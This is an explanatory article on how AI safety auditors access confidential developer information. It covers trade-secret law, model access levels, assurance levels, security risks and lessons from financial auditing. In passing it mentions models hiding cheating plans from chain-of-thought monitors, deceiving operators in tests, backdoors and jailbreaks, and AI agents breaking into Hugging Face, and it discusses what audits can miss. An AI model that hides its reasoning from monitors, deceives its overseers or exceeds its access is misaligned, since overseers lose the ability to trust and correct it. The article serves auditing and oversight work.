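# Handling of sensitive information and trade secrets in AI safety audits

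## What information is sensitive in an AI safety audit, and when is it a trade secret?

In a safety audit of an AI company, independent auditors from outside the company check its claims about the safety and security of its systems, and the practices behind those claims. They can rarely settle much from public information, because the company keeps most of the relevant evidence private, such as how it trained a model, what it found in its own tests, and who can copy the model's files. The auditors need to see enough of this evidence to judge the claims, but it must be kept from rivals, thieves and people who would misuse it.

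The fullest definition of an AI safety audit is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Several of its 48 authors work at auditing organisations and so have a stake in how audits are defined. Under this definition, auditors verify particular claims, such as how much computing power a training run used, and also evaluate the systems and practices of the developer (the company that builds the model) against relevant standards. The audit covers the whole company, including models that only its own staff use, its protection against theft, and how its managers make safety decisions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives a narrower definition, which covers outside evaluations of the most capable models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. The difference matters for secrecy because an auditor who only tests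 a model can sometimes work through much the same interface as a customer, while an auditor of a company has to read its records and talk to its staff.

Few organisations do this work. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists Apollo Research, METR and Irregular among others. Apollo looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals, METR measures how much substantial work a model can do by itself, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. Governments also run tests. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. In an embedded assessment, outside staff work inside the developer with some of the access employees have. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research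 lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that will analyse models during training runs.

Developers also test their own models, and they can usually see more than outsiders can, but they aren't independent. The company that profits from a release also decides whether its tests were good enough, and Brundage and colleagues point out that this can put pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Someone testing a public product may be independent of the company, but sees only what the company has chosen to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. The problem arose well before there was a finished model, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo has its own reasons to want deeper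 access, but the point about timing doesn't depend on them.

### The kinds of sensitive information

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's assessors may receive model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, depending on the evaluation. These materials are sensitive for different reasons, which determine who a leak would harm.

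Commercial secrets are the most familiar kind of sensitive information. They include training methods, the division of computing power between projects, and the data mixture, meaning which sources a developer trains on and in what proportions. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from a Stanford CRFM project that scores developers on openness, found that OpenAI named the crawler it uses to collect web pages but did not disclose its five largest sources of public training data. A rival could copy a good mixture for a fraction of what the developer spent to find it. An auditor needs much the same list of sources to check whether the developer removed dangerous biology papers from the training data.

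Security secrets are information that would help someone steal a model or get round its defences. The main example is the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer's filters and account bans don't apply. Security secrets also include known weaknesses in safeguards, such as a jailbreak that a tester has found and the developer has not yet fixed. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model gives help it should refuse.

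Hazardous knowledge is dangerous no matter who owns it. For example, if a test shows that a model can talk a novice through a difficult step in growing a pathogen, the record of that test contains the instructions. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold the details of their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models, which describe in detail how an attacker might use a model to cause harm with such weapons.

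An AI safety audit can involve personal data. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, gives the example of an AI system that makes loan recommendations. An evaluator might need personal data about the applicants to find out whether the system discriminates. The applicants have no say in the contract between the developer and the auditor, but they are harmed if it fails to protect their data.

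The last kind is information that is sensitive because of a court case or a market. Legal privilege lets a client withhold certain communications with its lawyers from an opponent. California sued OpenAI in autumn 2026 and cited the Hugging Face break-in, so a memo by OpenAI's lawyers about that incident would interest both an auditor and the state's attorneys. Market-moving information can be as simple as a date. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) treats the timing of an evaluation and the identity of the developer as information for the researchers directly involved. It warns staff against forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. Even saying that METR does not have access to a model can leak information, since it narrows down the alternatives.

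A single document can fall under several of these headings. The transcript of one biological test may contain hazardous instructions, the wording of an unfixed jailbreak, and the model's raw chain of thought (the unedited reasoning it writes before answering). Removing the instructions does not make the rest safe to publish, because the jailbreak could still be used and a competitor might learn how the model works from its chain of thought.

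### The legal test

Companies use "trade secret" loosely, and the law does not. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) protects information only if it meets three conditions together:

1. It is secret. People who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get hold of it.
2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
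3. The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret.

WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, notes that this wording follows the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on the subject. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) is close to it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, has a model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, that splits the US definition into the same three elements. The current US test depends on what is known to another person who could obtain economic value from the information, and hardly at all on what the general public knows. For a training method, this means in practice what other AI developers know.

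Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, a novel combination of public material can be a trade secret even if each part is common knowledge. The data mixture can therefore qualify even if every dataset in it is public. It has commercial value as long as competitors would have to find it by expensive trial and error.

The third condition depends on the developer's own conduct. An archived manual for federal prosecutors, the U.S. Department of Justice's *1127. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three—The Information Was a Trade Secret*, warns that information might not qualify if any low-level employee of a very large company could access it. AI companies cannot assume they meet this condition. In November 2026 Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* relayed a Reuters report in which five people familiar with OpenAI described overly broad access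 to internal documents. Much of the code was in one shared repository, where staff could read technical details of projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI answered that its most sensitive projects are in separate, restricted systems and that the repository does not contain the weights. The report does not show that OpenAI has lost a trade secret, but a developer has a weak case for withholding a document from an auditor as too secret if its own staff can browse it freely.

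The term "trade secret" also covers less than companies might like. According to the Justice Department's manual, what a company considers its "crown jewels" is often well known in the industry, in which case it isn't protected. The European Union's trade secrets directive excludes trivial information and the ordinary skills employees pick up at work, and it allows rivals to discover the same method independently.

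It is hard to decide whether an embarrassing audit result is a trade secret, for example when a model deceived its operators in a test and the developer released it anyway. The directive's preamble counts information as commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business interests or ability to compete, which, read generously, covers such a result. The US wording leaves room for a similar argument, since a competitor could profit from the disclosure. But a competitor would learn nothing from the result about how to build a better model, and trade-secret law mainly exists to protect that kind of know-how. Neither text settles whether the result qualifies. When a developer claims that a test result is a trade secret, an auditor has good reason to ask which facts satisfy each of the three conditions.

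### Why confidential disclosure and publication differ

A developer can show a trade secret to an auditor without losing trade secret protection, provided that the auditor has a duty to keep it confidential. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, US courts have held that information may remain a trade secret after its owner shares it with licensees, vendors or other third parties for limited purposes, so long as the owner takes reasonable precautions such as a non-disclosure agreement. The information still meets the three conditions for a trade secret because competitors do not know it, it keeps its value to the developer, and the agreement is itself one of the reasonable steps. If the auditor breaks the agreement by disclosing the secret, the disclosure is unlawful under EU law and the developer can sue.

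The same logic applies to public bodies. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that an explicit government guarantee of confidentiality gave companies a reasonable expectation that the regulator would honour it. Under the European Union's directive, an auditor may lawfully acquire a trade secret in an audit that the law requires, but the auditor's duty of confidentiality still applies.

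Once information is published, it no longer meets the first condition for anyone. A patent filing or an employee's careless talk at a conference can have this effect, and at least one US court has held that an anonymous internet posting can be enough even if it stays up only briefly. The developer may still recover damages from whoever leaked the secret, but no court can make competitors forget a training method, and the directive's preamble accepts that the holder can never return to the position before the loss. This explains much of developers' caution about audit reports, because wrongly withheld material can still be published later, while publication can't be undone.

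Legal privilege is easier to lose than trade secret protection. In US courts, a company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider can lose the privilege even if the outsider has promised to keep the advice confidential. A confidentiality agreement that protects source code may therefore not protect a legal memo.

Trade-secret law is the wrong way to protect security secrets and hazardous knowledge. It protects the holder's competitive position, which the holder may give up at will, but nobody can waive other people's safety. The weights of an outdated model may have no market value and still be useful to a criminal. A method for making a toxin cannot be a trade secret if an old journal has published it, but a model's clear, corrected version is still dangerous. Damages compensate a company for lost earnings and do nothing for the victims of an attack. Protection must therefore depend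 on the harm a leak could do, and it must bind the developer as well as the auditor. It must also last longer for a working pathogen protocol than for a jailbreak, which loses most of its sensitivity once the developer has fixed it.

### Three flows of information

Information moves in three directions during an audit, and a rule that works for one can be useless for another.

When a developer shares material with an auditor, the aim is to limit who sees it and what they can take away. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. When a developer provides an unreleased model, staff refer to it only by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see the model's outputs. These measures guard against accidental leaks and intruders, but they do less about what an auditor remembers. Brundage and colleagues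 see a benefit in auditors working with several companies, because they can spread good safety practice among them. But those auditors could also pass a developer's methods to a competitor, so the contract has to let them share general lessons while forbidding them to share particular techniques.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes one arrangement for deciding what an auditor may tell the public. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives the text in advance and may request redactions (the removal of confidential passages) of intellectual property "and other non-public information". That phrase covers much more than trade secrets, because a fact can be non-public even if it has no commercial value and disclosing it would endanger no one. However, Transluce may say publicly if the restriction meaningfully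 affected the conclusions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

Auditors also have information to protect from developers. They often rely on unpublished tests, and a developer that obtains the questions can train its model on them, so that the model scores well without having become any safer. This can happen without bad faith if an auditor runs a test on the developer's machines, which may log the questions, and the log is later included in training data. The auditor can then no longer trust scores on that test, even in later audits.

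Brundage and colleagues call for protecting audit criteria from gaming, but contracts seem to address this flow less than the other two. In the pilot, Transluce will be able to use some of its own evaluations on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. Transluce's announcement describes OpenAI's redaction rights in some detail and mentions no matching limit on what OpenAI may do with Transluce's tests, although the agreement itself may contain one.

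### The case for access and the case for caution

An audit without confidential evidence relies on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues reflect this in their four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can give. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out serious deception only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. Readers of published results can seldom work out the exact test conditions, or whether the company toned down or left out a bad finding. A developer can also answer a request for evidence by saying the material is confidential, and an outsider who never sees it cannot tell whether the developer is protecting real secrets or hiding a problem.

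Developers also have serious reasons to limit access. Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts, list theft of the model, tampering, stolen login credentials and access that outlasts the evaluation among the dangers of letting third parties in. Espionage against AI companies is a current concern. The Mediafax report also covers the arrest in October 2026 of an OpenAI engineer, whom the authorities accuse of planting a recording device in a conference room for executives. The accused was an employee, so the case is hardly an argument against auditors in particular, but every additional person with access gives a thief another target. If careless access allows the weights of a dangerous model to leak, the harm will extend beyond the company's shareholders to the public.

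Too much caution about sharing information also harms audits. Hurel and colleagues describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access for fear of leaks and evaluators then lack the information for an effective assessment. As of December 2026, most access is voluntary, so the developer usually decides how to balance confidentiality against access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's pilots as a step no one was forcing the company to take. In its pilot, Transluce can ask for more access as the work goes on and OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.

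## How much must an auditor see, and what does each kind of access put at risk?

How much an auditor must see depends on the claim being checked. If a developer says its model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, an auditor can test that by asking the model. Other claims are about events inside the company that may leave little trace in the finished model, such as a claim that no grader saw the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

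In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, the model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The scores often come from graders, which are language models that read a transcript of the attempt. Developers monitor the chain of thought because a model that plans to cheat may write the plan down. If a grader also reads the plan and lowers the score for it, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. A developer that relies on this monitoring therefore has good reason to keep the chain of thought away from graders.

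Two leading developers have accidentally let graders see the chain of thought during training. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, reports that this happened in some of the training of OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI discovered it only when it built an automatic detector and ran it over past training runs. At Anthropic, the same kind of exposure affected 8% of training episodes (single attempts at a task) for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that this error went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed far fewer episodes, most of them near the end of Opus 4.6's training. An auditor checking a developer's claim that graders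 did not see the chain of thought therefore has to allow for honest mistakes as well as lies.

### Access to the model

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to work. The levels are the paper's interpretation of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

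AL1 is black-box access, in which the auditor sends prompts and reads the replies. The auditor can still get much more than a customer does. Charnock and colleagues include in AL1 versions of the model saved during training, the raw chain of thought, and a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests. The auditor can also switch off the filters that screen prompts and replies. The developer supplies basic information, such as the standing instructions it gives the model and a list of its safety measures, and gives the auditor at least 20 working days.

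AL2, or grey-box access, adds a partial view of the model's internals. The auditor can see the probability that a language model gives to every possible next fragment of text, which makes rare behaviour much easier to measure. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who only reads replies may need tens of thousands of them to notice, while one who sees the probabilities can estimate the rate from far fewer. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, to find out whether an ability that the developer tried to suppress comes back.

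AL3 is white-box access. The auditor can read and change activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text) and can use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. The developer also hands over its full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of its training data, and its rules on which employees can access the model.

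Charnock and colleagues think leading developers could clearly provide AL2 access. They wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model, though the researchers relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements. Even AL1 allowed more time than was usual at the time, since outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025.

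*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Prompting can therefore reveal faults but can't establish that there are none. For example, an auditor will see the effect of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, only by happening to use the trigger. The results also depend on which questions the auditor thinks of.

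When a model refuses a request, an outsider can't tell whether the model itself refused or a filter stepped in. This matters because a thief who steals the weights will run them without the filter. Asking the model to explain itself is little help, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them.

With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for prompts that make the model fail, where a black-box tester has to guess. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and trying the results on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues also consider an audit of whether a model panders to its users' politics. A black-box tester can compare its replies to conservatives and liberals, while a white-box tester can also check whether the model's activations encode the user's politics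 at all. If the tester finds that they don't, that is better evidence that the model won't pander in this way than any number of even-handed replies. It isn't proof, since the tester may have looked for the wrong pattern, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, take the same side and compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They point out that a model can behave very differently from one product to another, while inspecting its internals may reveal a harmful ability regardless of the product. However, most of the evidence for this comes from open models, because researchers have been free to examine their internals. Three of the people who made the 2024 argument also worked at Apollo Research, which needs access to do its work.

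*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It carries less risk than deeper access, and its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. An auditor can recognize a dangerous reply by reading it, whereas a pattern in the activations needs interpretation. This is a good reason to start with black-box tests, but they offer little help to an auditor who has to show that something is absent.

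The access labels are unreliable because papers define them differently. Charnock and colleagues count the raw chain of thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues list chain-of-thought outputs under grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the auditor's own examples as grey-box, but Casper and colleagues put it beyond grey-box. An audit report is therefore much more informative if it lists what the auditors could do than if it only describes their access as "grey-box".

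### Evidence about training

None of these levels would let an auditor settle the claim about graders. The weights contain no record of what a grader read, so even access to every activation and gradient would not be enough. The missing evidence falls under what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box access", which includes source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own findings. Charnock and colleagues cover some of this, but they do not list training code or reinforcement-learning logs at any level, understandably, because their subject is dangerous capabilities. A developer could therefore grant everything in AL3 and leave this claim unchecked.

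Outputs are the weakest evidence here. An auditor might find a model's chains of thought suspiciously tidy, but a well-behaved model writes tidy reasoning too. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI looked for damage after finding its own error and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. If a developer that knows which models were affected finds so little, an outsider who doesn't know has almost no chance of spotting the error from outputs alone. Output tests measure whether the exposure did any harm, not whether it happened. Replies that every customer can read are not trade secrets, but raw chains of thought may be if the developer keeps them hidden, because a competitor could train its own model on them.

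Documents show what the developer meant to do. A design document may list the graders and the text each should receive, so an auditor could catch a grader whose specification includes the chain of thought. But if the developer hasn't noticed a bug that departs from the design, its documents will be wrong even though it wrote them in good faith. A detailed description of how the developer rewards its models is probably a trade secret, but a one-line policy against grading the chain of thought is hardly one, since a competitor gains nothing by reading it.

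Interviews help an auditor decide where to look. An engineer may remember a grader the team added in a hurry, or admit that nobody ever checked what the graders received. But staff can't report a fault that nobody has noticed, which would have been the case at Anthropic for a long time. An engineer's spoken account of the reward system can be as much a trade secret as a written one, but an admission that nobody checked the graders' inputs contains no know-how a rival could use.

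Training code shows how the software assembles the text that goes to a grader. Suppose it removes the model's reasoning by deleting everything between an opening and a closing marker. If the model sometimes leaves out the closing marker, the deletion may fail and the reasoning will reach the grader. An auditor who reads the code can suspect this and confirm it by running the code on an invented transcript, without using real training data. The code can't show how often the failure happened. It also can't show whether the developer ran this version, so the auditor needs a record that links each training run to its version of the code. Of all the evidence here, the code has one of the strongest claims to be a trade secret.

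Logs are the most direct evidence if they preserve the exact text each grader received. A single episode with reasoning in that text disproves the claim that graders never saw the model's reasoning. The complete logs would reveal much about how the developer trains, including the tasks it uses and how it scores them, and are very likely a trade secret. It is less clear whether the number of episodes in which a grader saw the reasoning is also a trade secret, because that number is an embarrassing result rather than a method.

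An auditor can catch a common error by reading a small number of episodes. If a fraction *p* of episodes is affected, the chance that a random sample of *n* episodes contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Anthropic's 8%, a sample of 36 episodes would miss the error less than 5% of the time, and a sample of 50 would miss it about 1.5% of the time. If the error affects one episode in a thousand, the auditor needs about 3,000 episodes to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. The sample has to be random across all training. If the developer picks the runs, the sample can easily miss an error concentrated near the end, like the earlier one in Opus 4.6. No sample can fully confirm the developer's claim that no grader ever saw the chain of thought. Confirming it takes a search of every log, which is how OpenAI found its own errors.

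### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues cover this kind of evidence as well as the model. The cost figures below are their estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, and the last column gives their view as of January 2026.

| Level | Evidence the auditor sees | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
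| AAL-1, limited assurance | Black-box access to several versions of a model, some documents, a few interviews, company statements about training | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Yes, early pilots had taken place |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use, some training data, interviews across several teams | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | By early to mid-2026, with investment |
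| AAL-3, high assurance | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, checks on the hardware, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

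At AAL-1, the developer in the example would sign an attestation, a formal statement that no grader saw the chain of thought. The auditor could compare it with the documents but would mostly have to trust it, and would have missed what happened at Anthropic. At AAL-2, the auditor gets samples of the training logs. If the samples are random and include the graders' inputs, they will almost certainly reveal an error that affects 8% of episodes. The auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

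AAL-3 addresses the possibility that the developer has left something out. Brundage and colleagues envisage "proof of training", a cryptographic record that ties the logs to the computation that produced the model, together with an account of all the computing power the developer used. A developer that wanted to hide a training run would then have to explain the missing computing power. At AAL-4, the evidence must remain reliable even if the developer takes every opportunity to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare this to the verification of arms control treaties.

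Most of the extra money and disclosure required above AAL-2 therefore goes toward protection against lying. The known failures at OpenAI and Anthropic were mistakes, and sampled logs could have caught at least the larger one. This record supports the paper's recommendation of AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced. But it is a poor reason to rule out the higher levels, because successful deception would not appear in it.

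The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be accurate about one model but misleading about the company, because developers keep many versions at once and the most visible one may be the best behaved. The claim about graders could be true of a flagship model but false of the smaller model sold alongside it. To check the claim, an auditor must first find out which training runs went into which product.

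### Seven risks of letting auditors in

Hurel and colleagues at RUSI have made the most detailed attempt to set out what each kind of access puts at risk. They name seven categories:

- Model theft gives someone a working copy of the model. The thief may take the weights, or may use distillation, which means training an imitation on a large number of the model's answers.
- Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
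- Model manipulation changes the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor, and so affects everyone who uses it afterwards.
- A jailbreak or safety bypass gets past the safeguards and leaves the model as it was.
- Accidental exposure needs no attacker, only a mistake such as a badly configured storage folder.
- Credential compromise is the theft of an auditor's login.
- Access persistence means that an auditor's access stays open after the work has ended and someone exploits it.

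They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. These are the ratings for six of its eight kinds of access, with a dash where the matrix has no rating.

| Kind of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Persistence |
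|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
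| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

A "high" rating here means only that an attack would be much harder without this kind of access, not that the attack is likely or would do much damage. Prompting is rated "high" for jailbreaks and reading the internals is rated "high" for theft, but a jailbreak that the developer can fix next week is a much smaller loss than a stolen model.

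The ratings rest mainly on judgement. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, some in three online workshops between October and December 2025 and others individually, then asked participants and outside specialists to comment on drafts. They also drew on published research and reported incidents, but they call the ratings "indicative" and ask for data from real evaluations to correct them. Google's funding is a possible conflict of interest, since Google is a developer that auditors may want to examine, but evaluators took part alongside developers, and the paper argues for more access under better controls.

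Few of the incidents the paper cites involve anything like an audit. One concerns a former Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets, and another involves stolen logins for a sales chatbot. The closest is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The example for access persistence is a contractor's folder that had been open to anyone, which the paper itself calls a misconfiguration. These cases show that the risks are real in general, but they don't show how often auditors leak secrets, and the paper doesn't estimate it.

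The paper describes access persistence as amplifying threats across every type of access, yet its matrix gives persistence no rating for reading a model's internals or for training data. A forgotten login that can still read the weights is an obvious danger, so a developer shouldn't take a blank cell to mean that there is no risk.

For the claim about graders, the nearest row is training data, because Hurel and colleagues include training methods and pipelines there. The main danger in that row is reconstruction, since a competitor who learned the methods could use them. Blocking large transfers helps protect the weights, because they are an enormous file that nobody can memorise. Training methods need different precautions, because an auditor may be able to remember one or fit it on a page of notes.

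Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls for the risks they identify. To guard against theft, they suggest session logs, an environment from which nobody can export files, a contractual duty to destroy data afterwards, and secure enclaves (hardware-isolated parts of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read). To guard against reconstruction, they suggest need-to-know approval, interfaces built for a single task, and contract terms that restrict competing use. They also suggest logins that require a hardware key and expire automatically, and a checklist for both sides to complete when the audit ends. For jailbreaks, the controls include a limited testing period and an agreement on how to report findings.

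The list of controls has no entry for model manipulation, even though the paper describes permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. The closest item is a sandbox, an isolated environment, for fine-tuning. A simple precaution would be to let auditors alter only a separate copy of the model, which the developer never puts into a product and deletes afterwards. That would remove most of the danger to users, although the copy would still need protection from theft.

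### Does deeper access always cost more security?

Hurel and colleagues write that each step up in access allows a more rigorous evaluation and carries a greater security risk. Charnock and colleagues say much the same about white-box access. This is a sensible rule of thumb, because if the same person works in the same room for the same number of days, showing them more can't reduce what they could leak. But a developer can change the room, the number of days and what the person is able to do, and the rule can then easily fail.

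An auditor with shallower access can sometimes do more damage to a model. Charnock and colleagues' definitions treat reading a model's internals as deeper access than fine-tuning it through an online interface. But an auditor who can fine-tune the model could remove its safeguards without seeing the weights, while one who can only read the internals can't plant a backdoor. The ratings in the matrix don't rise steadily with depth either. Plain prompting has a higher rating for jailbreaks than reading the internals does.

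Letting auditors read without copying is safer still. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever analysis they like through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In another version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and the developer runs the finished tests on the real one. The LLaMA leak shows the risk of giving out copies of a model, as Meta had done. But the interface has to be well designed. Casper and colleagues note that handing over a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be a serious risk, while certain numbers computed from the weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct the model. Even the output probabilities available at AL2 can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture.

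Sampling lets an auditor examine training records in depth without seeing all of them. Fifty complete episodes from the training logs, including everything the grader was given, are deeper evidence than any number of chatbot replies, and they would reveal much less to a competitor than the full logs. However, a small sample misses rare errors, and it may be worthless if the developer chooses the episodes.

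Time limits have a similar effect. A week of supervised white-box work gives an intruder fewer chances than a year of black-box access through an unmonitored login, and the matrix lists long-term querying as a way to gather information gradually. But a time limit doesn't stop someone from copying a file in a minute, so it works only together with a ban on exports. A time limit can also ruin the audit. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator with under three weeks usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and that extra information is of little use to someone who has no time to read it.

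Working on the developer's premises allows all of these limits at once. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but thought it unfeasible at the time. OpenAI's embedded assessments came more than a year later. Casper and colleagues argue that on-site auditors may pose less risk than the developer's own researchers, whom competitors regularly try to hire. That is plausible for trade secrets, but the argument depends on auditors facing the same sanctions as employees, and Casper and colleagues doubt that developers could arrange this by contract alone.

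For the claim about graders, an auditor could work at the developer's office on a machine that can't export files. The auditor would read the code that assembles the graders' inputs and draw random episodes from every relevant training run. The developer would search all the logs and report how many grader inputs in each run contained the model's reasoning. The auditor could test the search by planting a few invented transcripts that contain reasoning and checking that it finds them. None of this requires the weights, and it would test the claim better than months of white-box access to the finished model.

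## How do other industries let inspectors examine secrets?

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of what AI audits can learn from other fields, compared 13 audit schemes, including those for organic food, medical devices and nursing homes. All of them gave auditors some way to see confidential information, and the study concludes that protecting proprietary information is no reason to shut out AI auditors. That conclusion is a little hasty, because established inspection schemes usually have a licensing body, a court or a regulator that can punish an auditor who misuses a secret, while a voluntary AI audit relies mostly on a contract.

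### Financial audits

A financial auditor reads a company's private records, such as its contracts and bank statements, and publishes an opinion on whether its financial statements give a fair picture. Investors rely on the opinion without seeing the records. Brundage and colleagues see a close parallel with AI. The system card, which a developer publishes to describe a model's abilities and risks, corresponds to the financial statements. The developer's safety and security measures correspond to internal controls, the checks a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts.

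An auditor's duty of confidentiality comes from the profession's rules as well as the contract. The code of ethics issued by IESBA, the accounting profession's international ethics board, forbids accountants to disclose a client's confidential information or to use it for their own, their firm's or anyone else's advantage. The duty continues after the work ends, even if the information has since become public. The code's rationale is that clients share information more freely if they know it will stay confidential. The code allows disclosure in some cases, such as when the law requires it or a professional body is reviewing the accountant's work.

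Two of the code's more detailed rules would suit AI auditors. An accountant who takes on a new client may use experience gained with earlier clients but not their confidential information. Under the code, firms should also get permission before they reuse client information for research or benchmarks, and explain whether anyone could identify the client from the result. Many AI auditors publish research, so it would help to settle this before an audit starts.

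In the United States, state rules directly require accountants to keep client information confidential. The Code of Arkansas Rules' *Confidential client information* forbids licence holders to disclose it without the client's consent. The Illinois Administrative Code's *Confidential Client Information* has a similar ban, with exceptions for valid subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) and for reviews of the accountant's work. An accountant who leaks therefore risks a lawsuit and the loss of the right to practise. AI auditors had no such licence when Brundage and colleagues called for an accreditation programme in January 2026. *Outsider Oversight* suggests three offences for which an AI auditor could lose its credentials: selling information to a competitor, using the data for anything but the audit, and neglecting security.

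Financial auditors record their evidence and reasoning in working papers, which stay private but let another accountant check later whether the evidence supported the opinion. A court can still demand these papers, for example under the Illinois exception for subpoenas. An AI developer fighting lawsuits, such as OpenAI, has reason to worry that a court could also demand a safety auditor's notes.

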